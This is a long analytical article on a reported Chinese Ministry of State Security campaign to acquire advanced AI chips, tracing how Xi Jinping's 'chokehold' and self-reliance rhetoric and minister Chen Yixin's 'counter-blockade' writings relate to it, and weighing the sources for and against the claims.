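# Xi Jinping's "chokehold" and "counter-blockade" campaign and Chinese intelligence work on AI chips

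## The November 2026 report and the background it assumes

On 21 November 2026 The New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, had run a secret campaign concerned with advanced AI chips for at least two years. Developers use these chips to train and run large AI models, and the United States and its allies restrict sales of the best ones to China. The article, by Chris Buckley and Julian E. Barnes, described the campaign as part of President Xi Jinping's much larger drive to make China self-reliant in technologies that other states could withhold from it. This account relies on other outlets' summaries of the article, not on the original.

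A working group leads the campaign. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, created the group, and several foreign officials told the Times that it reports directly to him, according to *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026). Its two jobs are reportedly to help Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country, and to collect intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains (*China’s spy agency made AI chips priority*, a summary by the Indian news agency PTI in Nagaland Post, 2026).

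Any large intelligence service might study a foreign industry that its government depends on, but helping companies get around another country's trade law is much less routine, and that part of the allegation most needs evidence. "Acquire" also covers more than "smuggle". A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a data centre abroad without any chip crossing the Chinese border. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that figures in the known chip cases, offered Chinese customers that kind of access, according to *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026), a summary for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

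Faisal and a Turkish summary, Anadolu Ajansı's *NYT*, describe the group's assignment as support for "counter-blockade" work. The Chinese government uses "blockade" for the restrictions that Washington calls export controls, and "counter-blockade" for official efforts to overcome them.

### The ministry and its minister

China's government founded the MSS in 1983. The ministry spies abroad, hunts foreign spies at home and guards the Communist Party's hold on power, so it does work that the United States divides mainly between the CIA and the FBI. Provincial and city bureaus do much of its foreign work. The ministry sought foreign technology well before anyone reported a chip campaign. In 2021 a US jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of its Jiangsu bureau, of conspiring to steal aircraft-engine secrets. Buckley and Barnes reported that the ministry now gives this work higher priority. In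 Faisal's summary, an agency that had long concentrated on threats to Party rule now treats Western technology barriers as one of its central concerns.

Chen Yixin became minister in late October 2022. He had worked in Zhejiang province while Xi was its Party secretary, and came to the MSS from the Party commission that oversees the police and the courts. As minister, he has repeatedly described the struggle against Western technology restrictions as an important duty of the agency, most recently in an April 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. According to Anadolu Ajansı, Alex Joske, a researcher on Chinese intelligence who directs security work at the consultancy Garnaut Global, told the Times that Chen is signalling to the Party leadership and the ministry's own staff that AI competition with the United States is a long-term, top priority. By telling the leadership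 that the agency is working on a problem Xi cares about, Chen may be describing a real change in its operations, trying to secure credit and money for it, or both.

### The chips and the controls

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numerical settings, and nearly all of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers. An AI chip can do thousands of these calculations at once, compared with a few on an ordinary processor, and it has very fast memory beside its arithmetic units so that they do not sit idle. Developers link thousands of these chips to train one model, then need more to answer users' requests. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them.

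Weaker chips can do the same work in larger numbers, but they use more electricity and lose more time passing data between them. A country without the best chips can still develop AI, but it pays more for each model and can train fewer of them. Chinese leaders treat this as a matter of national power. Ding Xuexiang leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body that directs national technology policy. In May 2026, he toured energy and computing sites around Beijing. He called computing power an important measure of a country's overall strength, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua that 陳 cites.

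The US controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell China chips above certain performance levels. The rules covered chips made outside the United States with American technology, which matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. They also covered equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could not buy the machines and make the chips itself. As 陳 summarises it, Washington said it was worried that the chips could help China break encryption or design new weapons.

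Washington has since both tightened and loosened the controls. It tightened them in 2023, and Nvidia designed weaker chips, such as the H20, to stay within the limits. *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026), an AFP dispatch in The New Indian Express, reports that President Donald Trump then cleared a stronger chip, the H200, for export to China in 2025, over objections from China hawks in both parties. The H200 is advanced but is not Nvidia's best chip. The chips a Chinese company could buy openly therefore changed between 2023 and late 2026, so "restricted chips" refers to different products at different points in the alleged campaign.

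"At least two years" before November 2026 means that the campaign was under way by late 2024. If Chen created the working group as minister, it dates from late October 2022 at the earliest, when the controls were already in force. The officials' account does not give a start date between those two points. A group set up in the first weeks after the controls would look like a direct response to them, but one set up in 2024 would fit just as well with something later, such as the tightening of 2023 or the worldwide rush to build data centres after ChatGPT.

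### Who stands behind each claim

Nagaland Post reports that Buckley and Barnes drew on current and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. The summaries name none of them. The claims about the working group's existence, its direct line to Chen, its two jobs and the length of the campaign are all based on these officials' accounts.

Sources on three continents are better evidence than a single leak from Washington, but they may not be independent. Allied intelligence services share their findings, so officials in three capitals may be repeating one agency's reporting, and a reader cannot tell whether they are. Some of these officials also serve, or used to serve, governments that enforce the controls and benefit if the public believes smuggling is a Chinese state operation. None of this makes the account false. The details are specific, and two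 reporters at a newspaper with a great deal to lose if they were wrong judged them sound enough to print.

Other parts of the article rest on material that anyone can check. Chen's articles are public, as is the founding of the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, although Anadolu Ajansı notes that the commission's budget and plans are not. These sources show what Chinese leaders want and which bodies they have set up to get it. They contain no reference to a team for smuggling chips, but public documents would not be expected to contain one.

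Joske is the only outside expert the summaries name. Joske told the Times that the ministry is comfortable working through business fronts and using people as sources without telling them whom they serve. 陳 and Anadolu Ajansı credit the remark to Joske, but Faisal credits it to "officials". The difference matters because Faisal's wording can make an outside researcher's description of the ministry's general habits read like an official's account of this operation. Anadolu Ajansı calls the unnamed sources "sector officials", while the other summaries call them security and intelligence officials. The second description is very probably right, since the PTI, Newtalk and Faisal versions agree on it.

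According to 范 (2026), in *中共國安部追AI晶片 美查走私鏈*, published indictments and press releases from the US Justice Department do not name the MSS as a defendant and contain no finding that it directed any chip deal. Intelligence officials allege that the ministry played a role, but so far this has been neither charged as a crime nor established in court.

The summaries also do not give the working group's name, founding date, size or budget. They do not connect it to a particular shipment or give the number of chips it helped to obtain, so a reader cannot tell whether it accounts for most of the chips that reached China illegally or almost none. Private smugglers have their own strong motive, since banned chips sell at a premium. The most important gap for an argument about causes is that the summaries do not describe any order to the ministry from Xi, Ding or the commission. Intelligence officers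 call such an order, which tells an agency what to collect or obtain and for whom, tasking.

### What Beijing has denied

Several of the summaries add that China has rejected the espionage allegations as "pure fabrication". Nagaland Post, Faisal and 陳 all apply the phrase to the separate case of Alice Huang rather than to the whole campaign. US officials allege that the MSS worked with her, a Chinese businesswoman and former Megaspeed executive, to spy on Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Alice Huang has not answered the Times's requests for comment.

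None of the three gives a speaker or a date for "pure fabrication". The Chinese statements that do have dates use other words, and every one of those that addresses spying came before the article on the working group:

- On 30 October, the day after the Times first reported the allegation about Alice Huang, an AFP reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it. The spokesman Guo Jiakun called the report "groundless speculation" and an attempt to smear China, in the English wording of Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).
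- At about the same time a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to talk of "Chinese spies" and put China's technical progress down to independent innovation, according to РИА Новости's *Посольство Китая призвало США прекратить клевету в адрес Пекина* (2026), a Russian state agency report.
- On 9 November Guo called the "so-called Chinese spy allegation" unsubstantiated, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).
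- On 12 November another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, told Washington to "stop fabricating such 'spy' narratives as a pretext for imposing a technological blockade", in the translation that The New Indian Express carried.

Mao's answer comes closest to the phrase, and it applies beyond the one case. Mao also said that China's technological progress comes from its own innovation and from open cooperation. That claim, if completely true, would rule out the reported smuggling campaign. But it is about Chinese technology in general, and Mao made it nine days before anyone asked the foreign ministry about the working group in print, so it cannot count as an answer to the charge.

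The foreign ministry, which speaks for China abroad, is separate from the MSS. According to Faisal, the MSS did not respond to the newspaper's questions about the campaign. Two days after the article appeared, a Reuters reporter asked Guo about Trump's remark that the United States wants to sell China only relatively backward chips. Guo replied that China had already made its position on US export controls clear, 刘 (2026) reported in *特朗普称只想向中国出售相对落后的芯片，外交部回应*. That exchange did not mention the working group either. Silence is weak evidence about whether the reports are accurate, since intelligence agencies seldom discuss their operations in either case.

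### The claim about causes

The summaries differ in how closely they tie the spying to Xi. PTI writes that the ministry's campaign "is part of" Xi's broader effort to achieve self-reliance and overcome foreign restrictions, which could mean only that the two share an aim. Faisal goes further and takes the Times report to suggest that Beijing has "enlisted" the intelligence services to close the gap that the controls opened, which implies that someone assigned them the task.

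The weaker version is easy to accept but explains little. The MSS pursued foreign technology before the 2022 controls, and it might well have turned to AI chips without any campaign from the leadership, because the chips had become valuable and hard to get. The stronger version is the one worth testing: that Xi's campaign set the goal of freeing China from technologies that others can withhold, that the Party then organised a national effort, and that the MSS received a part in that effort, which its working group on chips now carries out.

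## What Xi Jinping means by "core technologies" and "chokeholds"

If Xi's campaign gave the spying its purpose, his instructions to officials should reflect it. Most of the relevant speeches are public, at least in part. In them, Xi uses three terms that are easy to confuse. Core technologies (核心技术) are technologies China wants to master. A chokehold (卡脖子) is a danger that comes from buying some of them abroad, and self-reliance (自立自强) is the remedy.

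### The terms

Xi Jinping defined core technologies on 19 April 2016 in his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, given to officials, executives and experts in Beijing. He said the term covers basic and general-purpose technology, "asymmetric" or "trump card" technology, and frontier or disruptive technology (Xi, 2016). According to a commentary on the provincial news site Zhejiang Online (2016), general-purpose technology keeps development going, trump card technology acts as a deterrent, and disruptive technology determines how industries upgrade.

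This definition does not refer to foreign suppliers. Xi said that in these areas China stood at the same starting line as other countries and might take the lead if it moved early. So a technology can be "core" even when China already makes it well.

"Chokehold", literally "gripping the neck", describes a relationship. Chinese producers need something, another state controls the supply, and that state can stop them by withholding it. Xi has not published a test for when this is the case, but the speeches imply four conditions:

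- The buyer cannot do without the product.
- The buyer cannot replace it quickly.
- One supplier, or a few allied ones, can stop the whole flow.
- The government behind the supplier would actually do it.

If any of these is missing, the dependence is an ordinary import, perhaps an expensive one.

The difference shows in a 2016 list by the State Council, China's cabinet, of fields in which the country had to build up research and industry by 2020. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025) summarizes the list as including high-end general-purpose chips and chip-making equipment alongside water pollution control and new drugs. Water treatment matters a great deal to China, but many countries sell it, and no government would gain much by refusing to. Advanced chips, by contrast, come from a handful of companies in countries allied with the United States.

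Self-reliance means being able to develop and make critical technology at home, though China can still import it. The practical test is whether China controls its supply. A factory that buys foreign machines but could switch to adequate Chinese ones if it had to is not in a chokehold. In April 2026, the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, paired self-reliance in science and technology with supply chains under China's own control, according to Beijing Institute of Technology's *2026 年 5 月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026), a collection of official texts for Party members.

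### How the wording hardened, 2006 to 2020

The claim that core technology cannot be bought predates both Xi's rule and the 2022 chip controls. The State Council wrote in a 2006 science plan that "real core technologies cannot be bought" in fields vital to the economy and national security (translation by the Center for Strategic Translation). At the time, officials expected Chinese companies to learn these technologies by joining the world economy.

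Xi took up the idea in the April 2016 speech and made it sound more urgent. He called core internet technology China's "vital gate" (命门), a term from traditional medicine for a point on which life depends, and said that other people's control of it was the country's greatest hidden danger. He compared an internet company that relied on foreign core components, however big it grew, to a house on someone else's foundations. He also said that China could not get the technology with market access or money. Since the 1980s, China had offered foreign companies access to its market if they shared know-how with Chinese partners. In effect, Xi was saying that this bargain had failed to deliver the most important technology.

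In the same passage Xi warned against the opposite mistake of innovating behind closed doors, because China would learn how far behind it was only by competing with the best. Some people wanted China to abandon foreign technology and start afresh, while others wanted to build on foreign work, and Xi found both views too absolute. He spent much of the speech complaining about how China organised research. He said that money had been spent without clear results, departments guarded their own interests, and projects could end as reports on a shelf instead of products. A speech to a national cybersecurity conference, published in English by China Daily (2025), calls for the same balance "between openness and self-reliance".

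In February 2017 Xi raised core technologies at a symposium on national security work. The setting suggests a link between technology and security work, but Xi asked for more research and development and more guidance from the market, according to Lanzhou University's *学习参考* (2025), an anthology of his remarks on security.

The United States demonstrated a chokehold on 16 April 2018, when the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not build its products without American chips, and within weeks it halted its main operations. Washington lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid a large fine and replaced its leadership. The ban made it much harder for a Chinese planner to argue that the fourth condition was only theoretical because American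 companies earned good money from chip sales to China.

Xi spoke at a national cybersecurity conference four days after the ZTE ban. He described core technologies as 国之重器, which New America's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center* (2018) translates as an "important instrument of the state". China Daily openly linked the speech to ZTE and concluded that China must spare no effort on core information technologies. The Party did not release the full speech at the time, so DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) is based on a Xinhua summary. New America reported that Xi toured high-tech plants soon afterwards, calling for self-reliance and praising China's Cold War achievements.

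The best-known line followed on 28 May 2018, in a speech to members of China's academies of science and engineering. Xi said experience had repeatedly shown that key core technologies cannot be asked for, bought or begged for (要不来、买不来、讨不来), and that China could secure its economy and defence only by holding them in its own hands. He also told the scientists to work hard on the areas where others had China by the neck. Chen Yixin reused the three-part line in the April 2026 *Qiushi* article, which Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *理论学习参考* (2026) reprints.

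In the surrounding passage, Xi was urging scientists to innovate at home, and he used the line to explain why they could not wait for foreigners to help. He did not list theft among the methods he dismissed as useless. A suspicious reader could take that omission as a hint, but the passage gives little support for this reading.

By 2020 Xi wanted China to have leverage of its own. On 10 April that year, with Covid-19 disrupting factories and borders, he spoke to the Party's Central Financial and Economic Commission, and *Qiushi* published the text in November. He said China should build a domestic supply system that could keep the economy running if others cut it off. It should also extend its lead in fields where it was already strong, such as high-speed rail, power equipment, new energy and telecoms equipment, so that international production chains depended more tightly on China. China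 could then retaliate against foreigners who deliberately cut off supplies, and so deter them. Xi had spoken of "trump card" technologies in 2016, and this speech made their purpose clearer.

Xi also wanted other countries to have something to lose. This is a different aim from self-reliance, because a country could protect itself from chokeholds just by having its own supplies.

In September 2020 Xi told a meeting of scientists that many chokehold problems arose because Chinese research in basic theory had not kept up. By that reasoning, copying a foreign product would not fix the underlying weakness.

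### AI, basic research and the visit to Ulanqab

Xi applied these ideas to AI when he led a Politburo study session on it on 25 April 2025. He told colleagues to remain self-reliant, focus on applications and use the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), in which the state directs money, laboratories and companies towards chosen goals. He named high-end chips and basic software as core technologies to master, and asked for AI hardware and software that China could control itself.

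This speech comes closer than any other in the series to the subject of the alleged MSS campaign, but it was given too late to have started the campaign, which was reportedly under way by late 2024. Any instruction that did so would have to predate the speech, and perhaps came from the general demand for core technologies, which had included high-end chips since at least 2016.

At a symposium in Shanghai on 30 April 2026, Xi called basic research the source of the whole scientific system, according to a Xinhua report reprinted by Huazhong University of Science and Technology. He wanted basic research to get a larger share of research funding, along with better conditions for scientists and more tolerance of failure. Ding Xuexiang, who chaired the meeting, tied the work to self-reliance. Basic research can take decades to produce results, so this spending would not help a Chinese company that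 needed chips for a data centre the following year.

Xi turned to data centres on 16 October 2026, when he visited a high-tech zone in Ulanqab, a cold and windy city in Inner Mongolia. He heard about the local computing industry in an exhibition hall, according to Xinhua's *乌兰察布这样打好绿色算力产业牌* (2026). The city had 190,000 P of computing power by August, more than nine-tenths of it for AI. One P is a quadrillion calculations a second. Nvidia's H200 performs about that many at a precision common in AI training, so the city's total would very roughly equal 190,000 H200s on paper, if the city counts computing power the same way. Inner Mongolia Daily's *总书记为算力产业发展引航聚力* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 172,000 P in operation.

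Guo Xiaoling, who runs the city's big-data bureau and briefed Xi, told the newspaper that Xi asked in detail about electricity and water use. Xi also asked whether national policy had supported the industry when the city began planning for it in 2013. People's Daily's *一见·冷凉气候里的热产业* (2026) reports that he described the national computing network as one of six networks the state is planning. The others include the water system and the power grid, so computing now ranks with basic infrastructure. China Daily's English report, *Xi* (2026), led with nature conservation, the other half of the day's programme.

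Xi reportedly also compared the effort to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat across China in the 1930s, which the Party remembers as a founding ordeal. The comparison does not appear in the *Inner Mongolia Daily* account, the *People's Daily* commentary or Xinhua's feature on the city. Xi did use the image on 20 January that year, in a speech reprinted by Beijing Institute of Technology. He told provincial and ministerial leaders that the "new journey" was a new Long March, and named outside suppression and containment among the things they had to face. But that speech was about the new five-year plan and officials' fighting spirit, and the passage does not mention chips.

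The three Chinese-language accounts do not identify who made the processors in Ulanqab's data centres, and Xi's quoted remarks do not mention chokeholds. The visit is still relevant because local wind power can slightly ease the chokehold on chips. Cheap power offsets part of the extra cost of running weaker chips, and foreign governments cannot cut off Inner Mongolia's wind.

### Processors, lithography machines and rare earths

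Nvidia's processors only partly meet the definition. The US government imposes the chokehold by stopping legal sales; Nvidia would rather sell, as the H20 showed. But Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already own, and they can do some of the remaining work on Chinese processors or with computing time rented abroad, at a higher cost. The controls therefore cannot stop Chinese AI development the way the ZTE ban stopped ZTE.

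Washington's clearance of the H200 in 2025 complicates the case further. From Beijing's side, the chokehold remains, because Washington can later refuse the licences it now grants. A planner who took Xi's speeches seriously would buy the chips and keep trying to replace them.

The most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon, are a much purer example of a chokehold. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells them, and the Dutch government has never licensed one for China. Chinese manufacturers can make fairly advanced chips on older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra step adds cost and spoils more chips. Smuggling one of these machines is also much harder than smuggling a few processors in a suitcase, because it weighs well over a hundred tonnes and needs ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep running.

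Knowledge is easier to transfer than machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. The prototype generated the right kind of light but had not yet produced working chips. If Chinese engineers turn it into a reliable production machine, the chokehold will end even if ASML never sells China anything.

China has a chokehold on rare earths, seventeen metals that go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and many other products. The ores occur in many countries, but China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, and rivals need years to build refineries. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven of the metals. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers stopped production lines for lack of magnets. All four conditions for a chokehold held even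 though the basic chemistry of refining is decades old, so a chokehold does not have to involve frontier technology.

Chinese officials called their rare earth restrictions lawful export controls, not a chokehold. Washington describes its chip rules the same way. Rare earths were not among the examples Xi gave in his April 2020 speech, but they gave China the power to retaliate that he had called for.

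### What Xi asks officials to do

Nearly all of Xi's instructions concern research, production or organisation. In the 2016 speech, he asked for roadmaps with deadlines, concentrated funding and alliances between companies, including one for high-end chips. He also proposed that the state publish a list of problems and let anyone capable take one on. Xi recalled that proposal in February 2020, when he wanted vaccines and drugs against Covid-19, according to China Pharmaceutical University's *习近平论科技创新（2020年）*. He also wanted Chinese users to adopt Chinese products before they were perfect, because use would improve them. The same reasoning also lies behind official pressure to buy Chinese chips.

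Officials have not always directed funding to the chokeholds. The Center for Strategic Translation cites work by the economist Barry Naughton and colleagues, who found that funding goes mainly to sectors where Chinese companies already compete well or soon could. That may be a sensible way to overtake foreign rivals, but it leaves some of the worst dependencies in place. Because the state's actions do not always match Xi's speeches, tracing an intelligence operation to a speech requires caution.

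Xi has also publicly called for obtaining foreign technology. In 2016 he asked officials to sort technologies by how China should get them. China could import some, as long as they were secure and controllable. It could import others, "digest" and absorb them as a basis for its own improvements, and it could develop others jointly with foreigners. It had to develop the most crucial ones alone. The import-and-absorb formula was in the 2006 plan, and in March 2024 Xi told a welder from Jiangsu that it had helped the People's Republic build an independent manufacturing base from nothing. At the 2026 symposium he asked officials to bring in researchers as well as train them, and to join global innovation networks.

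The public texts support buying technology, learning from it, joint research and recruitment. These are ordinary and mostly lawful methods, although foreign governments dispute how China has used them. In a 2018 report, the US Trade Representative cited the import-and-absorb policy as part of its case that Beijing pressed foreign companies to hand over technology. In the speeches discussed here, Xi does not tell anyone to evade export controls, smuggle goods or use intelligence officers. His May 2015 remarks to state security personnel, as published in the Lanzhou University anthology, concern loyalty and discipline and do not mention technology.

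This absence is only weak evidence, because a leader who wanted banned chips smuggled would not announce it, and the Party can hold back the full text of even a routine policy address, as it did with the April 2018 speech. The speeches do establish a motive. They also raise a problem because the 2016 sorting did not cover what officials should do when the seller's government forbids the sale of a technology they had planned to import. Xi's public answer since then has been to make the technology in China. The working group described to the Times would be another answer.

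Of the two jobs Chinese intelligence reportedly does, one fits Xi's definition better than the other. A smuggled Nvidia processor gives its owner computing power but not the ability to make another one, so a company that depends on such chips still relies on foreign technology. Intelligence on how foreign companies make chips and where their supply chains are weak is closer to what Xi has asked for, because it could shorten the research China has to do itself.

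## What "counter-blockade" means in state security writing

Chen Yixin calls the response to foreign bans on technology sales the "counter-blockade struggle" (反封锁斗争). Faisal uses the same term for the chip working group's assignment, but it is unclear whether the officials behind the Times article had heard the ministry use it internally or the reporters took it from Chen's published writing. Chen has explained the term fairly fully in print, and most of what it covers is domestic research and the protection of secrets.

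### Beijing's word for export controls

In its military sense, a blockade (封锁) is the use of armed force to stop goods from getting through. American licensing rules, not a navy, stop Nvidia's chips from reaching China. Beijing's word makes these rules sound close to an act of war, while Washington's term, "export controls", makes them sound administrative. Like a real blockade, the controls also bind companies in other countries, such as TSMC in Taiwan.

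The word has a long history in the Communist Party. In the early 1930s, Nationalist armies sealed off the Party's base area in Jiangxi, and the Party's trade offices brought in salt, cloth and medicine from enemy territory. Party historians describe this as a struggle against blockade. In August 1949, while Nationalist ships were closing Shanghai's port, Mao Zedong wrote that China's enemies could blockade it for eight or ten years, and by then it would have solved all its problems. The Party's past therefore offers two responses to a blockade, getting goods through it or learning to do without them, and officials today talk almost entirely about the second.

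Xi used the word "blockade" in his report to the Party Congress on 16 October 2022, nine days after Washington announced its first broad chip controls. He listed it with blackmail, containment and maximum pressure as things outsiders had tried against China. The controls probably did not prompt the word, because drafters work on such a report for months, and the passage looked back over several years and did not mention chips.

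Officials have since applied the term directly to AI. On 16 July 2026, the day before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China opposes "drawing ideological lines and imposing technological blockades", according to *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Lin did not name the United States in the remarks Sputnik quoted, and he offered to share China's experience with other countries. Mao Ning used the same word in her answer to the spying allegations in November and addressed it to Washington.

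Chen set out the case against the controls in September 2026, in the journal of China's internet regulator. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, reproduces the passage. Chen argues that some countries have built up a lead in AI theory, model design and computing power, and now use "safeguarding national security" as a reason to hold others back. He names four methods:

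- entity lists, on which a government puts foreign organisations that its companies may not supply without a licence
- controls on technology
- a monopoly over industry standards
- "closed-source ecosystems", in which companies keep their models' inner workings to themselves

In Chen's account, these keep other countries from importing advanced equipment and from improving their own research, and they split the world's AI supply chain. He also presents China as the generous party, calling AI an "international public good" that should help the Global South close an "intelligence gap", as Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

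Some of this is hard to dispute. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, which is roughly the motive Chen describes. Trump's decision to license the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue also makes it harder to argue that China cannot safely have such chips. The complaint about closed models is weaker. American companies mostly keep their models closed for commercial reasons and to limit misuse, and Chinese companies could do the same.

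Beijing also restricts exports on security grounds. In his April 2026 article, Chen calls for better "export control and security review mechanisms" (出口管制和安全审查机制) as part of counter-espionage. He uses the neutral term "export control" for China's restrictions but a hostile one for other countries'.

### The counter-blockade sentence, clause by clause

Chen's *Qiushi* article appeared on 15 April 2026, China's National Security Education Day. It is about how security work should support economic development under the new five-year plan. In the English translation on the newsletter Sinocism, Chen (2026) calls for struggles "against subversion, hegemonism, separatism, terrorism, espionage, and blockades". He then gives instructions for each struggle. The instructions on blockades are one long sentence in the Chinese text, which Huazhong University of Science and Technology reprinted.

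Chen begins the sentence by calling for China to "comprehensively" (全面) advance AI research, the AI industry and the use of AI in other sectors. The wording is Xi's, from the Politburo session of April 2025, although Chen does not credit him here. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reprints the opening of the September article, in which Chen does credit Xi and continues the quotation with a demand for better regulation of AI. Chen's April sentence leaves out that demand. The Ministry of State Security does not run the country's AI laboratories or chip factories, so at this point Chen is describing a national goal that other bodies mainly pursue.

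Chen then calls for a concentrated effort on chokehold technologies, the ones that others can withhold. The method he names is Chinese research, with more original innovation and more work on core technologies. He repeats Xi's 2018 line that China cannot get core technologies by asking, buying or begging. His main verb, 攻克, literally means to capture a fortified position, but Chinese officials routinely use it for solving a difficult technical problem.

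He then asks for better assessment of the potential risks of frontier technology, and for steps to guard against them. This clause comes closest to ordinary intelligence work. Judging what a new American model could do to Chinese networks requires knowing the model's capabilities, which its developer may not have published. An officer could reasonably cite this clause to justify collecting information on foreign AI companies, but it would be much harder to cite it to justify smuggling processors.

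Chen then calls for a dedicated effort to protect the "important instruments of the state". Xi used this phrase for core technologies in 2018, and Party writers also use it for rockets, dams and other showpieces of engineering. Chen also wants early warning of foreign attempts to steal China's key resources and core technologies. "Key resources" probably includes minerals and crops. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) links to an earlier translation of a 2024 ministry warning about foreign spies seeking rare earth secrets and hybrid seeds.

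The sentence ends with its purpose, which is to ensure China's self-reliance in science and technology.

Chen spends about half of it on building Chinese technology and half on guarding against risks and thieves. He does not mention acquiring anything abroad, secretly or otherwise, and the article does not contain the word "chip". Later he describes a programme to strengthen the ministry's foreign-related work. He writes there about protecting Chinese interests and investments abroad, though a reader might look to that passage for a hint of overseas operations.

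As with Xi's speeches, this omission is only weak evidence against the officials' account, but it means the article cannot confirm that account. Some accounts of the Times report obscure this. Faisal and Nagaland Post include the call to resist blockades and the opening words on AI but leave out the protective clauses. 陳 writes that the ministry made "obtaining" (取得) key technologies one of its goals for 2026. That verb could cover buying or stealing, and Chen did not use it in the sentence.

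### When the term joined the list

Chen's earlier *Qiushi* article, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, published in April 2024, named only five struggles: against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage. He added the sixth, against blockades, between then and April 2026. 陳 dates the change in the ministry's priorities to 2026, which is consistent with the two articles, although Chen may have used the longer list earlier in a speech or an internal document.

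An article Chen wrote in September 2025 falls in between. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that he accused certain countries of suppressing China's cyber technology industry and obstructing its cooperation with others, and called this the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity. The grievance was much the same as in 2026, but the label Jiang quotes is "cyber hegemony". Chen may still have treated technology restrictions as a matter of hegemony in late 2025, though an English news summary of a Chinese article is weak evidence about his wording.

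Much of what Chen now puts under counter-blockade was already in the 2024 article, under other headings:

| Subject | Struggle in April 2024 | Struggle in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core technologies and self-reliance | Hegemony | Blockades |
| Development of AI | None | Blockades |
| "Important instruments of the state" | Espionage | Blockades |
| Foreign theft of Chinese secrets | Espionage | Espionage and blockades |
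| Retaliation for foreign pressure | Hegemony | Hegemony |
| China's own export controls | None | Espionage |

The biggest change concerns AI. In 2024 Chen mentioned it as one of several newer security risks, alongside biology and data, and as a tool that could make his agency more effective. By 2026 AI came first in the instructions for a separate struggle.

Another difference makes it less certain that Chen was giving the ministry a new mission. In 2024 he introduced his list as "based on the responsibilities of national security agencies", so the five struggles were clearly the ministry's job. The 2026 list has no such phrase. Chen writes that China must wage the six struggles to create good conditions for its development, which could be addressed to the whole state. That reading would also explain why a spy chief's list includes the growth of the AI industry.

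Still, the other five struggles came directly from a list of the ministry's duties, and the author is the minister, so his officers would be unlikely to assume that the sixth was meant only for others.

### Hegemonism, sanctions and espionage

The table shows how closely these headings overlap, and a foreign chip ban could fall under several of them at once.

The struggle against hegemonism deals with the government that applies the pressure. In the 2026 text, Chen wants China to hit back when certain countries wage tariff, trade, technology and public-opinion wars, and in the same sentence he asks for more dialogue between the major powers. He puts "technology war" (科技战) here and not under blockades, which is a little surprising. He seems to separate the dispute with the other government from the work of replacing what it withholds.

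Counter-sanctions law is one tool for retaliation. China passed its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in 2021, and Chen listed it in 2024 among more than twenty national security laws of the Xi era. It lets the government refuse visas to foreigners, freeze their assets in China and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. In October 2024 Beijing sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supply from China and had to ration batteries to its customers. Such measures may deter foreign governments and companies, but they do not supply Chinese laboratories with processors.

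Counter-espionage is the ministry's traditional work. In 2026 Chen's instructions for it included rooting out moles and punishing people who feed secrets to the enemy. The clause on foreign theft in the counter-blockade sentence also describes counter-espionage, but only for technology and resources.

If Washington bans the sale of a new processor, designing a Chinese replacement is counter-blockade work as Chen describes it. When the foreign ministry protests the ban and the commerce ministry perhaps restricts a mineral in return, that belongs to the struggle against hegemonism. Freezing the assets of an American company that has harmed Chinese interests is a use of counter-sanctions law. When state security officers arrest an engineer for selling a Chinese chip design to a foreign agency, that is counter-espionage.

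Smuggling in the banned processor fits none of the four categories well. Counter-blockade is the only plausible one, because the smuggling punishes nobody and protects no secret. The officials' account classifies it that way, and the Party's salt traders of the 1930s are a loose precedent. The published definition allows this use of the word but does not require it.

### The September 2026 article and the ministry's fears

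Chen's second article of 2026 gives a better idea of what worries the ministry about AI. He begins with Xi's guidance, including the instruction to treat security as the "baseline requirement" (Cowhig's translation) for AI development. He then lists six risks. The fourth is the foreign technology controls described above, and the other five would remain if Washington lifted its controls.

Chen puts political security first. He notes that China had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026. He warns that hostile forces can now produce fake videos, rumours and automated commenters cheaply and in bulk, which he treats as a direct threat to the political system.

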